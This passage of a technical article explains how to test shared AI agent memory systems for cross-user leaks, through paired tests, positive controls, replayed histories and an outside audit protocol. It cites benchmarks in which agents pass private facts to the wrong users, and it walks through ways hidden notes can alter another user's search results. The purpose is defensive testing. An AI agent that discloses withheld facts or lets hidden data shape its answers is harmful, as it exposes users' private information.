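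The developers also found that in 4 of 28 searches, an agent missed a memory it was allowed to read. Hidden memories could have caused these misses by taking up places in the results, but confirming that would require repeating the searches with the hidden memories removed. The study covered only one tenant, so it didn't measure isolation between tenants.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that serve a whole team pass on facts they should withhold. Its 265 scenarios label each fact by whether the task calls for it and by which people may know it. An agent that schedules a meeting, for example, may need to know that someone is busy at ten, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. Even the best models tested didn't reliably withhold such details. Adding memory made agents better at leaving out inappropriate facts, but let more facts reach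 the wrong users.

The benchmark can detect leaks that permission checks miss, such as a model copying a private fact into shared memory. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers hid private facts among an agent's working files and checked whether those facts appeared in another user's memory. But none of these measures would detect a leak in the Apollo and Beta example, where Alice receives only her own four notes.

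### The paired test

A paired test keeps Alice's notes and query fixed and changes only Bob's notes:

```
paired_test(alice_notes, queries, bob_versions):
    for each query:
        expected = Alice's results from a new store
                   that holds only alice_notes
        for each version of Bob's notes:
            actual = Alice's results from a new store
                     that holds alice_notes and this version
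            require the same notes, order, scores and count
```

Each run needs a new store, because deleted notes can still affect word counts, cluster centres and caches. The clock and the dates on Alice's notes must also be the same in every run, or recency will change the scores. The tester should first run the search on two identical stores, because any difference between those results can't come from Bob's notes.

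The comparison should also include any identifiers Alice can see. If the system numbers everyone's notes in one sequence, the gaps between the numbers on her notes show how many notes other people have stored.

No single version of Bob's notes can reveal every leak:

| Bob's notes | Leaks they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to Alice's | Effects of the total number of notes, the range of scores or the reranker's link counts |
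| About Apollo in one version, about Beta in another | Word counts, query expansion and gaps in the ranks |
| Enough strong matches to fill every candidate list | Lost results |
| Unusually long | Average document length |
| Near-copies of Alice's | Duplicate checks and clean-up |

If each list holds 50 candidates, the third version needs at least 50 notes that outrank Alice's. The tester should also try numbers just above and below each limit, since one extra note can push hers off a list.

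Some versions of the test need to be combined because one effect can hide another. For example, Engram's rarity gate can hide the query expansion leak unless the store also holds many unrelated notes.

The queries should include both single words and combinations of words, since document frequency can change the order of results only when a search contains several words. The tester should also vary the number of results requested and test any phrase searches, autocomplete and filters available to users.

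Alice's notes also matter, because Bob can reverse the order of two of them only if their scores are close. In the earlier "apollo beta" search, one hidden Apollo note put her 12-word Beta note first. If her Beta note had been 34 words long, the hidden note would have raised its score from 0.61 to 0.70 and lowered her Apollo note's score from 1.20 to 0.88. The order would have stayed the same, so a test that checked only order would have passed. Testers should therefore compare scores even if users never see them.

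### Positive controls

If every version gives Alice the same results, either the system doesn't leak or the test data can't reveal a leak. To find out which, the tester runs a positive control by creating a leak on purpose and checking that the test fails.

The simplest control is to run the search with access control off and then delete Bob's notes from the results, which reproduces post-filtering. If Alice's remaining notes still match the expected results, the test needs better data. The deletion must come before the comparison, because otherwise the presence of Bob's notes alone would make the lists differ.

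A pipeline with several steps needs several controls, because Bob's notes might change the results through the candidate lists yet be unable to reveal a word-count leak. The tester should therefore reintroduce one leak at a time, for example by counting words over everyone's notes while keeping all the other restrictions in place.

### How Engram's tests measure up

Engram's tests come much closer to this standard than the isolation studies. Deng changes Bob's notes while keeping Alice's fixed. The candidate-list tests require identical order and merged scores, and they include a positive control. Other tests cover query expansion, reranking, duplicate checks, merging and fact extraction.

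Engram shares general patterns, called schemas, with everyone, and Deng also tested the filter that hides retired ones. Alice's ranking of facts stayed the same whether Bob had created and retired no schemas, one or several, and a control confirmed that the filter hides retired schemas. Anyone who sees a schema's identifier in search results can retire that schema for all users, a weakness that Deng accepts and documents in another set of tests. A setting that is off by default requires several users to agree first.

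Some of Deng's ranking tests passed even though Bob's notes still affected the pipeline, because an earlier fix or the reranker's cap kept the effect out of the results. Deng found those problems by checking the calculated rarity directly and recording which notes the reranker received.

A tester can extend this method by recording every note that each step reads during Alice's search and failing the system if any of those notes is hidden from her. This wouldn't catch leaks through shared word counts, which the engine reads as totals, so the tester also has to compare N, df, avgdl and other intermediate values across the versions of Bob's notes.

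Deng's fixes leave gaps that the existing tests don't reach. If the code works as the paper describes, these cases should expose them:

| Alice's notes and action | Bob's notes | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|
| Searches "apollo beta" with a 10-word Apollo note and a 12-word Beta note | One that contains "apollo" | Keyword order changes |
| Searches "apollo" with a 30-word note that has the word twice and a 5-word note that has it once | 50 of about 107 words, without "apollo" | Keyword order changes |
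| Asks for ten results | 50 that outrank all of hers in both lists | No results |
| Searches "notes" with eight matching notes about Apollo and ten about other things | Enough to fill the first 20 places | Query no longer expands |
| Saves a near-copy of her own earlier note | 32 closer copies | Engram keeps both of her notes |

The code and tests are public in the *Engram* repository under an open-source licence, so anyone can add these cases.

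### Checking how components interact

Two components that are safe separately can leak together, so Deng listed all 36 pairs among nine components: embedding candidates, keyword candidates, merging, fact extraction, duplicate checks, confidence scores, schema handling, query expansion and the reranker. Deng judged 17 pairs independent because the two components in each share no data across users and don't both contribute to a score. Tests covered the other 19. When the list had only seven components, two pairs lacked a test, so Deng wrote three checks for each, and all passed the first time.

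Six of the pairs judged independent combine a storage step with query expansion or the reranker. Deng reasons that the search steps read only stored notes that the user is allowed to read. But the storage steps determine which notes those are.

Suppose Alice has 15 notes that match the query "notes", and five of them mention Apollo, one fewer than Engram needs to expand the query. She saves a reworded copy of one of the five. Engram would normally discard it as a duplicate, but her colleagues have 32 private notes that are closer to the new copy than her old note is, so Engram keeps it. The colleagues then delete their notes. Alice now has six Apollo notes, so Engram expands her query to "notes apollo". The deleted notes still affect her ranking, through two components on Deng's independent list.

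A paired test of search can't find this leak because it starts with the same notes in Alice's memory each time. The tester has to compare histories, as in Goguen and Meseguer's definition, by replaying Alice's saves, searches and deletions with and without Bob's activity. Every response she receives must be the same in both runs. A program can generate these histories at random. Deng already uses Hypothesis, a Python library for this kind of testing, to check how schemas change state.

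A pair of components counts as "covered" if a test runs both, even if the test's data could not reveal a leak between them. Checking pairs can also miss a leak that needs three components.

### Results that vary between runs

An approximate index such as HNSW may return different results each time it is rebuilt, even from the same notes, because it makes random choices as it builds its graph. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because Bob's notes use up some of the random numbers and change which ones Alice's notes get. The tester has to build the index many times for each version of the stored notes and compare how often each of Alice's notes appears at each rank.

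Detecting a small effect takes many runs. Suppose one of her notes appears in 95% of searches without Bob's notes and 90% with them. With 100 builds of each version, the expected difference is only 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily hide it. With 1,000 builds of each, it is more than four times the standard error. Comparing two batches built without Bob's notes shows how much difference chance alone produces. A test that finds no difference only sets an upper limit on the size of the leak.

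Recording internal values can make a leak easier to detect. Burnat ran 2,000 paired trials on an index of a million passages, with and without a particular document. Guessing would identify the correct case 50% of the time. At the weakest privacy setting, an attacker who pooled the result lists of 20 accounts could tell the two cases apart 53.9% of the time, compared with 58.2% for someone who could see the internal scores.

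For a step that uses a language model, the tester can compare prompts instead of outputs. If a query rewriter receives exactly the same prompt no matter what Bob has stored, his notes can't affect what it is likely to write. While testing the other steps, the tester can replace the model's output with a recorded reply, so that the results of those steps can be compared exactly.

The search and the agent's final answer need separate tests. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) distinguishes between the selection of stored data, its placement in the model's context and the output that others can observe. Comparing the selected notes finds leaks that the model's wording could hide. Testing the answers shows how much of the leak reaches someone who can only talk to the agent.

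Testing only an agent's answers can make a memory system seem safer than it is. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) compared answers based on retrieved memories with answers based on the entire store, and concluded that agents sometimes disclosed less partly because the search had left records out. Improving the search could therefore increase disclosure.

Response times need a statistical comparison too. The tester should alternate between versions of Bob's notes so that a busy period on the server affects them all equally.

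### Auditing a provider from outside

All these tests require control over the system, which customers of a memory service usually lack. Burnat proposes a protocol that would let an outside verifier check a provider's search without seeing the documents. It is meant for services that keep one index per tenant and add random noise to similarity scores:

1. Before the audit period, the provider publishes cryptographic fingerprints of its embedding model, each tenant's index, the secret seed for the noise, and its privacy policy. The policy states how many colluding accounts the guarantee covers.

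2. For each query, the provider produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. The proof shows that the service used the published model and seed, added the noise before it chose the top results, and searched only the account's own tenant.

3. The provider enters each query in a ledger that it can't secretly rewrite, and gives the account a signed receipt. If the provider leaves out or alters an entry, the receipt exposes it.

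4. At the end, an agreed program looks for groups of accounts that sent similar queries. If the proofs and receipts are valid and no group exceeds the declared limit, the verifier issues a pass with a value of ε.

A pass certifies that colluding accounts within the declared limit can learn only a bounded amount about any one document from the search results. The bound includes the extra leakage that comes from accounts pooling their results. It doesn't cover text the model writes.

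Burnat estimates that one proof would take about nine seconds for an index of 100,000 documents, so the verifier would check only a sample of queries. Checking about 1,400 queries would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects at least 1% of queries, but could miss a rarer one. The collusion detector found every group of colluding accounts in simulations of three query patterns, but accounts can avoid detection by varying their queries enough.

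Passing the test wouldn't guarantee that Bob's notes have no effect on Alice's results, because the two share their company's index and the bound allows some effect. The guarantee is stronger between companies. If the results are the top matches from one tenant's index, other tenants' documents can't affect them. But the proof as written requires exact top matches, which an approximate index doesn't always return.

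### Evidence from deployed products

A search of arXiv, a research preprint site, found only one demonstration, Deng's, of hidden documents changing another user's ranking in agent memory. Deng used synthetic notes in a research system, not a deployed product. The search didn't cover news reports or the wider web, so other demonstrations may exist.

The closest evidence from live services concerns different leaks. MemClaw's search leaked memories directly by returning ones that agents had no right to read. MemClaw also rejects near-duplicates with an explicit error, as it did for 206 of 400 writes in one experiment. If it compares new memories with ones the writer can't read, that error would show the writer that a similar memory exists, even more clearly than Engram's silent discard does. The developers' experiments didn't examine this.

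*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) reports a two-account test of AI search services from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which share downloaded web pages between accounts. One account asked about a page through a personalised link, and five minutes later a second account asked about the same page through a different link. The second account never received the first one's version. This is reassuring about those page caches, but the researchers didn't test agent memory or look for changes in ranking.

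As Wang and colleagues did on GitHub, a tester could use two accounts they own, here Alice's and Bob's, and store only made-up text. The tester would repeatedly add and remove Bob's notes on the memory service while running Alice's search. If her results changed each time his notes did, that would demonstrate the leak. If they stayed the same, the service might be safe, or the two accounts' notes might be on different shards.
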